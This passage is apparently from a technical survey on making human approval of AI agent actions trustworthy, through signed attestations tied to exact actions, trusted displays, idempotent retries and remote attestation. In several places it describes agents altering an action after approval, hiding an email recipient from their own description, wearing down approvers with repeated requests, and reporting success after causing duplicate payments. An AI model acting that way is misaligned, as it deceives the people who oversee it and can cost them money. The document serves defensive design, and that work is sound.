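Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and pause them for approval. In eight, they could measure whether the action could change after a person had approved it, and in four of those it could. As far as they could tell, none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

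### What goes wrong without each part

Suppose an accounting agent proposes to pay a supplier called Brandt 4,800 euros for invoice 17, and the finance manager approves.

If the manager approves only "pay the Brandt invoice", the agent can still choose the amount and the receiving account. The attestation must therefore contain every value that affects the result. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires all these values to be fixed before the decision and treats any later change as a new action that needs a new decision. European payment rules already require something similar for the amount and the payee. Other actions have additional fields that matter, such as an email's BCC recipients. The action's description should not include the agent's explanation of the payment, because the explanation doesn't affect where the money goes.

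Programs can write the same action in several ways. In JSON, a common text format for data, the fields can come in any order, and the amount can be 4800 or 4800.00. The approver's device and the payment system need one agreed way of writing the action, called a canonical form, because otherwise harmless reformatting could invalidate an approval. Kodathala and colleagues use a published scheme, RFC 8785, which fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers.

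A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value, so changing an invoice amount changes the hash. The approver's device can sign the hash instead of the whole action. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds two precautions. The input must mark the length of each field, because otherwise invoice 17 with amount 4800 and invoice 174 with amount 800 would both be encoded as "174800". It must also include the type of object, so that the hash of one type cannot be used as the hash of another.

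Anyone, including the agent, can compute a hash, so a hash alone is no evidence of approval. The manager has to sign it digitally with a private key, and others can then verify the signature with the matching public key. A shared-key code is weaker because anyone who can check it can also forge it. Kodathala's earlier system used such codes, so its receipts could not prove to a third party who had approved an action. In the newer design, the user's phone signs the approval with a passkey, a private key normally used to log in. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, lists Ed25519, ECDSA P-256 and RSA with at least 2,048 bits as acceptable signature methods. The signature shows that somebody used the manager's key, but it does not show what the manager saw on the screen.

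The signed statement has to name the system that is to carry out the action. Otherwise, if the test and live systems accept the same key, a payment the manager approves as a test could move real money. Two live systems with separate records of past approvals could also each pay on the same approval. In *Agent Authenticator*, every signed assertion includes the identity of the receiving service, and the runtime fills it in so that the agent cannot choose it.

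Rules can change between approval and payment. If the company starts requiring two approvers for payments above 4,000 euros, the payment system may still accept the manager's approval unless it can check which rule that approval was based on. *Faramesh* (2026) records a policy version identifier sufficient to retrieve the exact rules in force at the time. Wu and colleagues add that any change to a policy's meaning must produce a new identifier, because otherwise someone could edit the rules and keep the old version number.

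The decision also relies on records, such as one showing that someone confirmed Brandt's account number by phone. If the attestation includes a hash of that record, the payment system can check that it is using the same record and that nobody has withdrawn it. An investigator can later find out which record was wrong.

An approval that never expires could still be used months later, when Brandt may have changed banks. An expiry time limits how old the facts behind an approval can be when it is used.

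All these values stay the same if the agent sends the attestation twice. A single-use number, or nonce, lets the payment system recognise the second request as a repeat. The payment system has to keep a record of the nonces it has accepted because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a nonce alone does not prevent a replay.

### The acceptance test

Let *x* be the action that somebody now asks the system to carry out. The signed record is A = (h, s, v, e, τ, n), and σ is the approver's signature on it. At time *t*, the system accepts the request only if

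An attestation of one high-stakes action must contain a hash of the action's canonical encoding, the identity of the gate it is meant for, the policy version, the evidence for the action, an expiry time, a single-use nonce, and a signature over a hash of the canonical encoding of these fields. Before allowing the action, the gate must verify the signature with the signer's public key and check that the hash of the requested action matches the one in the attestation. It must also confirm that the attestation is meant for this gate, the policy version is current, the action satisfies that policy, the evidence supports the action at the time of the check, the attestation has not expired, and the nonce has not been used.

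C puts its input into canonical form, H is the hash function, and ∧ means "and". The seven conditions are:

| No. | Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | V(pk, H(C(A)), σ) | The signature on the record verifies with public key pk, whose owner may approve this type of action |
| 2 | H(C(x)) = h | The requested action has the same hash as the approved one |
| 3 | s = self | The record names this system |
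| 4 | v = current ∧ P(x) | The policy has not changed since the decision, and it permits the action |
| 5 | E(x, e, t) | The evidence with hash e meets every requirement for this action at time *t* |
| 6 | t < τ | The approval has not expired |
| 7 | state(n) = unused | The grant with number n is still unused |

The grant in condition 7 is permission to carry out this action once, which the system issues based on the attestation. The agent must not be able to change the list of valid public keys, or any other list of approvers.

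### An approval for 4,800 euros

The manager signs at 10:00. The attestation contains these values:

| Part | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Pay 4,800 euros from the company's operating account to Brandt's account for invoice 17 |
| Hash, h | SHA-256 of the action in canonical form |
| Executing system, s | The live payment system |
| Policy version, v | 12, under which one manager may approve up to 50,000 euros |
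| Evidence, e | Hash of the record confirming Brandt's account number |
| Expiry, τ | 10:05 |
| Single-use number, n | 7301 |

Each of the following attempts starts from this approval, before anyone has used it:

| Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- |
| At 10:01, the agent changes the amount to 48,000 and attaches the approval | Condition 2 fails because the hashes differ |
| At 10:01, the agent changes the amount and also replaces h with the new hash | Condition 1 fails because the manager signed a record containing the old hash |
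| The agent sends the approved request at 10:02 and again at 10:03 | The system pays at 10:02; condition 7 fails at 10:03 |
| The agent first sends the approved request at 10:06 | Condition 6 fails |
| Two copies arrive at the same moment at 10:02 | The system pays one; condition 7 fails for the other |

The policy would not have stopped the payment of 48,000 euros, because the manager is entitled to approve that amount. Only the link between the approval and the exact action shows that she approved a different payment. The last row is correct only if the system checks the grant and uses it in one step.

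Making attestations single-use doesn't prevent every double payment. If the agent asks for approval twice and the manager signs twice, there are two valid attestations, each with its own attestation number. To stop the second payment, the policy must block any invoice the company has already paid, which requires the action to include the invoice number.

A hash treats two identical texts as the same action. Shivakumar and colleagues built a stricter monitor that ties an approval to one particular stored value, so it rejects both an edited summary and an identical summary that the agent has generated again. For a payment, comparing the contents is enough, because 4,800 euros to the same account is the same instruction whoever typed it. The stricter rule makes sense when a text's origin matters.

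Approving every payment separately also takes time, so a company with 40 small invoices might want one approval that covers them all. Kodathala and colleagues allow a signed grant to leave certain fields open within stated limits, for a fixed number of uses. *Agent Authenticator* has a similar signed mandate, and each assertion separately records whether the agent acted within the mandate and whether a person approved this specific action. Leaving fields open is reasonable for small, routine payments, but for an irreversible action it lets the agent make some of the choices that the approval was meant to settle.

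### Why the check and the effect must be one step

If the payment system marks grant 7301 as used only after paying, it can accept two requests while the grant is still marked "unused". The company then pays 9,600 euros, even though each request passed all seven conditions.

If the grants and account balances are in one database, a transaction solves this. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. In outline:

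```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE grants SET state = 'used'
 WHERE number = 7301 AND state = 'unused';
-- Cancel unless exactly one row changed.
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 4800
 WHERE name = 'operating' AND balance >= 4800;
-- Cancel unless exactly one row changed.
COMMIT;
```

The second request waits until the first finishes. It then finds no unused grant with that number, so it changes nothing. If the balance is too low, the database undoes both changes and the grant remains unused. A real system would also credit Brandt's account and check the other conditions inside the transaction.

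Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, explains why the balance check belongs there too. In his example, a policy program checks a shared account and approves a transfer, but another transaction lowers the balance before the money moves. A more detailed policy would not have helped, because the approval was correct when it was given. He proves that a system that cannot prevent other events from happening between its check and its action cannot match one that does both in a single step.

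The proof follows almost directly from that assumption. A payment system that locks the account during the check prevents other events from intervening, so it counts as a single-step system under Fernandez's definition. The more useful result is that waiting for a person's approval postpones the problem without removing it. If the agent asks at 9:40 and the manager approves at 10:00, the system must check the balance after the approval.

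Git solves the same problem for branches by moving a pointer only if it still has the expected value. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* likewise records the receipt, the permission used and the protected effect at a single point.

### What happens after a crash

With a single database, a crash in the middle of the transaction is harmless. When the database restarts, it has made either both changes or neither.

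A payment through an outside bank is harder because the company's database and the bank cannot normally share a transaction. If the company marks the grant as used and crashes before sending the request, Brandt gets nothing and the approval is gone. If it sends the request first and crashes before marking the grant, the bank may have paid while the grant still looks unused, and a restarted system might pay again.

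Marking the grant as used before taking an irreversible action is safer than marking it afterward, since a missing payment is easier to correct than a double one. But the company still has to find out whether the bank paid, and often the only sign of trouble is the lack of a reply.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the bank's list of payments and resending the request if the payment isn't there cannot always work. Suppose the request times out at 10:02. It may have been lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and the bank will process it at 10:20. Until 10:20 the list looks the same in both cases. Any procedure that eventually resends a lost request will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough, and Brandt then gets two payments. Waiting helps only if the company knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

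### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a number that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. If the bank has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The payment company Stripe works this way, and also rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. The sender can therefore resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply, and only one of the requests will take effect, even if the delayed original arrives later.

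Li tested nine language models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When a request timed out but took effect later, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. In a comparison of four models, making every service accept idempotency keys, with nothing else changed, cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking meant that the request took effect exactly once in 84% of runs, and runs averaged almost 50 simulated minutes. When the software attached keys automatically, the request took effect exactly once in 94% of runs, and runs took a minute and a half.

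The remaining duplicates came from retries that did not reuse an original key. None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key led to a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did, as did both retries in which the agent made up a new key. The broker should therefore set the key and derive it from the attestation, for example from number 7301. It also should not rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

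Keys prevent a second payment, but they don't establish whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the two separately by deliberately crashing an agent's software at fixed points. The full system recorded each action before sending it, attached a key and, after a crash, asked the target what had happened. In 200 crash and replay tests, it caused no repeated effects, while each of three simpler designs caused 117. When Xu changed only one thing and stopped the system from asking the target, it still caused no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that came just after the action took effect.

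For the transfer, the company should therefore do the following:

1. In one database transaction, check the seven conditions, mark the grant as used, and record that the payment is in progress.
2. Send the request to the bank with the key for 7301.
3. If no reply comes, ask the bank for the status of that key.
4. If the bank has no record of it, resend the same request with the same key.
5. If the status stays unknown, leave the payment marked as unresolved and alert a person.

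In step 4, if the first request never arrived and the company resends it at 10:06, the bank will pay after the approval has expired. A strict system would ask for a new approval, which would have a new number and so a new key. But the first request might still be delayed in a queue, and the bank could then pay twice. To prevent this, the new payment should keep the old key, or the bank should first confirm that it has cancelled the old request.

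With these precautions, Xu's full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest design, which may matter for routine file edits but hardly for transfers that a person has to approve. The system also did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved in tests that deliberately disrupted the saving of that evidence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases with a target that Xu controlled. A real bank may offer no keys or status queries, in which case the company should not retry automatically.

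### EBL-Core

EBL-Core, the specification that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, combines most of these requirements in one design. It splits the path from a proposal to an effect into four stages:

1. **Decision.** A program compares one exact action with a structured statement of the user's intent, the policies and the evidence. It returns "allow" or "deny", a reason, and a record of how it reached the result.
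2. **Release contract.** A second object ties the decision to its inputs, a validity period, an issuer and a single-use number. It does not give anyone permission to act.
3. **Grant.** If the contract verifies and the decision was "allow", an issuer creates permission to carry out that action once. The grant starts in the state ISSUED.
4. **Redemption.** The executing system checks everything again under current conditions. It then carries out the action and changes the grant to CONSUMED in one step.

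Because the contract is not a permission, an auditor can keep a copy but cannot use it to make a payment. The company can revoke a grant without altering the record of the decision. A refusal can also have a contract, but no grant can follow from it. A grant that has become CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED can never return to ISSUED. If the manager cancels the payment just as the agent tries to make it, the first change to reach the grant decides the result.

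The contract's listed fields include an issuer but no signature. EBL-Core assumes that nobody can forge a grant, so whoever implements it has to add a signature or protect the contract another way.

EBL-Core has two levels of policy. The root policy K sets limits that the operational policy P, which changes more often, cannot weaken. In the paper's example, K allows transfers of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and requires an approved recipient and a sufficient balance. P lowers the limit to 9,000 and adds a required number of approvers. An action must satisfy both policies and both sets of evidence requirements, so

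Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅).

K and P together never allow an action that K alone would refuse. If someone changes the limit in P to 20,000, K still refuses anything above 10,000. But an agent that can edit P can remove the requirement for several approvers, because that rule exists only in P. Any protection that must survive such an edit belongs in K, and the agent must have no way to replace K.

Each evidence requirement has one of five states: VALID, UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT. The evidence check is fail-closed, meaning that only VALID counts in favour of the action. An expired approval cannot count as consent, and neither can a lack of response from the approval service.

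At redemption, the evidence and surrounding context must be identical to those used for the decision. In the paper's example, the context includes the version number of the account ledger. On a busy account, an unrelated payment a second later could change that number and invalidate the grant. The person's approval might still be valid evidence, but the system would have to make a new decision. A design for everyday use would probably record only the facts that matter, such as "the balance is at least 7,500".

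### What the EBL-Core tests show

Wu and colleagues wrote a small implementation for financial transfers that gave the expected result on all 34 static vectors, which are fixed test inputs such as a malformed request or expired evidence. It passed all 15 lifecycle checks, which included changing a contract after the decision and using a grant twice. In 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, a cancellation raced against a redemption, and no effect followed a completed cancellation.

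The tests with simultaneous requests show that the rules can work in a program, but they were not demanding. One program held all the grants in memory and used a single lock to control access to them. The effect was a test event, not a payment. The tests did not involve an outside bank or a crash between the effect and its record, where exactly-once behaviour is hardest to achieve.

A separate verifier recomputed the decisions, which helped uncover a disagreement about how to classify an empty target. But the same team wrote both programs, and both use the same code for canonical forms and hashes, so a mistake in that code could go unnoticed.

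The authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach. They acknowledge that EBL-Core does not establish complete mediation, so an agent with another credential can still bypass it. They also acknowledge that it does not establish that the evidence is true. If a fraudster answered the phone when the paying company called to confirm Brandt's account number, the record could be VALID and the payment would still go to the fraudster.

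### Comparison with macaroons

Much of this builds on the 1960s idea of a capability, a token that names an object and what its holder may do with it. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are a well-known modern version. A service issues a macaroon, and any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on. For example, the holder could limit a general payment token to one supplier and to the next five minutes.

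Someone who receives a token cannot remove its caveats, because each caveat changes the code that protects the token. If k is the service's secret key, the first code is T₀ = MAC(k, id), where MAC is a keyed hash and id identifies the token. Adding caveat c₁ gives T₁ = MAC(T₀, c₁), and the holder passes on T₁ without T₀. The next holder cannot compute T₀ from T₁, but the service knows k, so it can recompute the chain and check every caveat.

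A macaroon could include the hash of the Brandt payment and the expiry time as caveats, which would cover conditions 2 and 6. But anyone who has the macaroon can reuse it until it expires, unless the service records each use. Its codes also depend on a secret that the service holds, so they cannot prove to an outsider that the manager, rather than the service, approved the payment. Wu and colleagues note that macaroons do not specify how a proposed action becomes a single-use grant. A company that already uses macaroons could keep them for the grant and add the manager's signature and a record of used numbers.

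## How can a human approver be sure of what is being approved?

An approver can be sure of what they are approving only if software that the agent cannot influence builds the display from the action itself, and the display shows everything that matters about the action. A valid signature doesn't prove that either condition was met, because the approver may have seen a description of a different action.

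Suppose the finance manager's phone shows "Pay Brandt 4,800 euros for invoice 17", but the record she is asked to sign contains 48,000 euros. She taps "approve" and her passkey signs the record. When the agent then requests a payment of 48,000 euros, the hashes match, the signature is genuine and the amount is within her 50,000-euro limit, so the payment system pays.

A passkey cannot prevent this, because the phone signs the data it receives without displaying them. Kodathala and colleagues analyzed this problem with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. If the page requesting the signature shows one action but submits another, they could still prove that the manager's device signed the exact record submitted, but not that she approved the action.

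### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" to mean that the document on the screen must match the data that the key signs. According to Weng, banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency) achieve this with a trusted screen, which the transaction details reach without passing through software that an attacker could alter.

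A 2018 EU regulation, which Kodathala and colleagues summarise, has a similar requirement for remote payments. The code that authenticates a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid, so nobody can use it for a different payment. The payer must also see both while authenticating, and so can notice a wrong amount or payee before approving the payment.

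An approver can check most payments from the amount and payee alone, but not other actions. In tests with a simulated approver, a display limited to these two fields let 20% of attacks through because it omitted details such as an email's extra recipient. A display of the whole action let 6% through. The approver's error rates were assumptions, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

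Even a payee's name can mislead the approver. In the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for purchases by agents, the signature covers the merchant's identifier, but the sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same.

### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, which is meant to keep the signing keys away from internet-connected computers. On 21 February 2025, thieves took control of the cold wallet during what Bybit (2025) called a routine transfer to another of its wallets. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible.

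The wallet required three signatures. The signers used the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, a wallet provider, and attackers had altered a script in that interface. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the script did:

1. The web page showed the signer the intended transfer.
2. When the signer went to sign, the script sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet.
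3. After the signature, the script put the original details back, so the next signer also saw the intended transfer.

The Ethereum network then carried out the transaction that the three keys had signed. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes a forensic report that found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The signers' systems may have been clean, but someone else had modified the web page they used as their client.

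The signers had a second chance to notice the problem on their hardware wallets. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays an account by Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last signer. He said that all the signers saw the correct address on the web page, and that he did not check the transaction on his hardware wallet before signing.

Checking the device might not have helped much. The web page showed a readable but false transaction, and although the device probably showed the real one, it was unreadable. Rivas and colleagues compared how the two transactions look in common wallets and found them easy to confuse, because most of the content is long strings of digits and letters. The most important difference was one field, which changed from 0 to 1 and let outside code run with control over the cold wallet. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same type in January,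 so a careful signer might have accepted this one too. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) also describes the difference as nearly impossible for most users to detect.

### When the agent writes the prompt

Many coding agents have a built-in weakness, because the agent writes the text that the person approves. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, warns that a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command. It recommends that this software show its own warning in a separate row before the agent's words.

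Kodathala and colleagues measured how much an approver's decision depends on the source of the text it reads. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient whom it left out of its description. Fifteen language models from nine companies acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read a card that a gateway outside the agent's reach had built from the actual request.

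Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because placeholder text in the test messages looked like a mistake. Excluding those refusals, the rate was about 2%. The test used models rather than people, and a busy manager may read a long card less carefully than a model does.

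The card still included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Including it made little difference to the models, but it left the card with no protective effect for a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. When the researchers removed the explanation, the figure fell to 5%. For an irreversible action, it seems safer to leave the explanation out and show the manager the invoice instead.

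### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng published a definition of a trustworthy approval prompt in June 2026 and called the property Consent Integrity. It involves a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts each action before it runs. If *A* is the action and R(*A*) is what the person sees, a system has the property when four conditions hold for every consequential action:

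1. **Truthful rendering.** The mediator computes R(*A*) from *A* itself and not from anything the agent wrote about it.
2. **Faithfulness.** R(*A*) contains the facts that matter for security. These include network destinations, code fetched from the internet, access to credentials, irreversible destruction, added privileges and writes outside the project.
3. **Trusted path.** The person sees R(*A*) and answers through a channel that the agent cannot write to, cover up or answer by itself.
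4. **Binding.** No other action can run on the strength of that approval, which the mediator enforces by comparing hashes.

At Bybit, the web page failed the first and third conditions. The hardware wallets probably met those two but failed the second. Only the binding worked as intended, and it committed the signers to the wrong transaction.

The second condition is much harder to meet for a shell command than for a payment. A payment has a few fields with fixed meanings, so software can turn it into a sentence without much interpretation. As the junction case showed, a command such as `python3 cleanup.py` contains almost no information about its effect. An attacker can also encode a command so that a reader can't understand it even from the exact text. The agent that supplies the command may also be trying to deceive the reader.

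Weng's mediator undoes common encodings, reads the scripts that a command starts, and tracks which files came from the internet. No analyser can explain every program, so Weng sets a weaker target of no silent bypasses. A silent bypass is a harmful action that runs with neither a warning about the relevant fact nor a mark that the mediator could not inspect it. To avoid these, the mediator shows every relevant fact that it can reliably extract, and marks an action as uninspectable if it cannot classify it.

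### Two tests of the prototype

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by others. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages lists examples of their normal use. The prototype prompts for approval when it finds a specific danger or cannot inspect the command, and otherwise lets the command run.

| Result | Abusive commands (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
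| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype missed its target because 133 abusive commands passed silently. They varied in seriousness. Eighty-five wrote to scratch folders, 19 wrote project files that could do harm only if a later step used them, and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 exploited features of otherwise harmless tools.

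The uninspectable mark appeared more often on ordinary commands than on abusive ones, so it doesn't help a developer tell them apart. A prompt that names a danger is more informative, because it was over three times as common on abusive commands as on ordinary ones.

In daily work the rate would probably be lower than 87.0%. The ordinary commands came from 6,503 tools, far more than any one developer uses, and the prototype marked 83.4% of all the commands uninspectable only because their tool was not on its trusted list. An operator could add a team's tools to the list, but all 133 silent passes went through trusted tools, so each addition may also let more abuse through. Weng concludes that a mediator that only analyses commands at the boundary can choose where it falls on this trade-off but cannot avoid it.

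The tests cover only part of the design. Weng built the analyser, the display text and the hash comparison. He assumed that every action reaches the mediator and that the agent cannot interfere with the display, but he built nothing to enforce either condition. He did not test the prototype with a commercial agent or with people, so the tests do not measure whether a developer would understand the prompts.

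### Showing the effect instead of the command

Prompts that display only a command have contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

A monitor that holds back file changes, as KAIROS does, can avoid some of this guesswork. In the junction case, it could have let the cleanup script finish and then displayed "55,550 files deleted, 48,218 of them in the live project". The developer would almost certainly have rejected that, and nobody would have had to predict what the script would do.

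The cloud provider's server is the best place to build the display for the production volume, because it has more information about the volume than the agent's request does. The prompt could show the volume's environment, its size, the time of the last write and whether a usable backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

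Deleting a volume, like making a payment, is a request with a fixed meaning. An operator who wants trustworthy approvals should therefore offer irreversible actions as separate, narrow requests and keep the agent from performing them through a general shell.

### Approval fatigue

A truthful display helps only if the approver reads it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The types included running destructive commands and reading secrets.

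Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and chance could explain the difference. The habit was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The researchers suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

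The answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative of developers. Still, the answers are consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. Weng's prototype would prompt for 95.9% of the ordinary commands in his test. At that rate, a developer would reach 50 prompts after about 52 commands.

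Frequent approval also doesn't show that developers trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver. If a client stops asking after 50 quick approvals, it may therefore be doing so because the developer was tired.

Asking for approval less often can help if the remaining prompts cover the right actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became less careful with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions with no prompts, 35% with prompts for everything, and 31% with prompts only for amounts and new payees. Most of that 31% came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation cannot show which policy is best.

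Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user sees fewer prompts, but a plan to "remove unused storage" leaves the agent to decide which volume is unused. Plan approval suits reversible steps, but the deletion needs a separate prompt. Replacing the person with a classifier, as auto mode does, avoids fatigue, but the classifier makes errors of its own.

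A hostile agent can also deliberately tire approvers by sending requests until somebody approves one. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven agent runtimes for a limit on the number of requests, and none had one. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Against a simulated approver, these limits reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is still far too high for irreversible actions.

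### Approval on a separate device

Moving the prompt to a phone takes the decision off the computer where the agent runs. Malware that controls that computer can change a prompt on its screen or click "approve", but it cannot do either on a phone it does not control.

Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with approval through a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer and found no benefit from the phone. The results were the same in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version also offered to approve similar actions in future. But the tests never let the attacker alter the computer's display, which is the threat that a phone guards against. They show that a phone adds little when the computer's display is trustworthy, but not how much it adds when the display isn't.

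Bybit's signers had separate devices, and the theft still succeeded. A separate device helps if it builds its own readable display from the data it is about to sign and the approver reads that display. A phone that loads its approval page from an altered server shows whatever that server sends.

A phone also makes careless approval easier. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that a notification on a locked phone let the user refuse a request but not approve it. One-tap approval should be available only for requests that the checker has not flagged. When the user stops the agent, the software should withdraw all open requests, so that a late tap has no effect.

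### Does a second approver help?

Two-person approval protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because neither is enough to authorize an action alone. It can also catch mistakes, but how many depends on what the second person reads.

Let *p* be the chance that one approver misses a harmful action on a truthful display, and *q* the chance that a display is false. Suppose that a false display deceives everyone who reads it and that people's own mistakes are independent. If *n* approvers share one display, the chance that a harmful action gets through is

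q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

If each approver has a separate display, and the displays fail independently, the chance is

(q + (1 − q)p)ⁿ.

The table uses *p* = 20% and *q* = 5%, which are invented values for illustration.

| Approvers | One shared display | Separate displays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A second reader of the same display helps in this example, because most of the risk comes from human error. But no number of readers can reduce the risk below 5%, the chance that the display is false. If an attacker has already altered the shared display, *q* is 100% and extra approvers add no protection. This happened at Bybit, where three signers relied on the same web page. Similarly, the 15 language models that approved the email with the hidden recipient all read the same false description.

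Two phones that load the same web page share its faults, so a second screen is not necessarily an independent check. People's mistakes may not be independent either, since a second approver who sees that a colleague has already agreed may look less carefully. For the Brandt payment, the manager could approve on her phone while a colleague opens the pending payment in the bank's own system and compares it with the original invoice. The colleague should not see the manager's decision first.

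One of the approvers can also be a program that reads the transaction data directly. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. A rule that allowed only plain transfers to Bybit's own wallets would have blocked the altered transaction, whatever the web page showed. It would also have blocked the legitimate January transaction of the same type, so Bybit would have needed a separate procedure for exceptions.

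## Can remote attestation make a client-side check trustworthy?

Remote attestation can show a server that a client is unmodified by providing hardware-signed evidence of which software the client is running. This removes the main weakness of a client-side check, because a modified client can copy the genuine client's requests but cannot produce this evidence. However, the evidence only identifies the software, so it does not establish that the software's check is good or that the agent has no other way to take the action.

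Remote attestation is also different from an action attestation, which records the approval of one exact action.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the roles involved. The IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards, published the document in January 2023 for information and not as a standard. It has three main roles:

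- The **attester** is the machine that has to prove its state, in this case the one running the client.
- The **verifier** examines the attester's evidence. It could be a service that the company runs.
- The **relying party** acts on the verifier's result. For the production volume, this could be the broker that holds the credential for deletions.

The attester needs a part that the client cannot influence, because a modified client could otherwise send false reports about itself. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) uses "attestation" for a weaker check, a comparison of hashes within a single process. The paper acknowledges that this check produces no signed report and that full remote attestation would measure much more.

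A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide the protected part. The processor isolates it so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. A single protected area is often called an enclave, and some TEEs protect an entire virtual machine. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the chip derives a private signing key from built-in secrets, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a separate key to encrypt the enclave's memory.

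Suppose the company runs its client in a TEE, and the client always asks the developer before it deletes a production volume. The protocol could work like this:

1. The client's publisher computes a measurement of the approved version, which is a hash of the software that the TEE will load. The verifier stores it as the known good value.
2. When the client starts, the TEE measures the software it actually loads.
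3. When the client wants to delete a volume, the verifier sends it a fresh, unpredictable nonce.
4. The client creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and requests a report. The report contains the measurement and a hash of the nonce and the client's new public key.
5. The hardware signs the report.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement, and sends the result to the broker.
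7. If everything matches, the broker briefly accepts deletion requests that the client signs with its new key.

In symbols, the report is R = (m, d), where *m* is the measurement and *d* is the data that the client adds. Let σ be the hardware's signature, pk the hardware's public key, m* the known good measurement, *n* the nonce and *k* the client's public key. The verifier accepts the report only if

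V(pk, R, σ) ∧ m = m* ∧ d = H(n, k).

The measurement usually covers several layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the kernel before running it. The kernel could then measure an application. Each layer has to measure the next one before starting it, because a malicious layer already running could hide its own changes.

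The measurement must also cover the settings, because someone could start an unmodified client with its prompts switched off. The deployment in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) measures the startup commands as well as the software packages. Its language model server starts only after the protected virtual machine and the graphics processor pass their checks.

### Where a modified client fails

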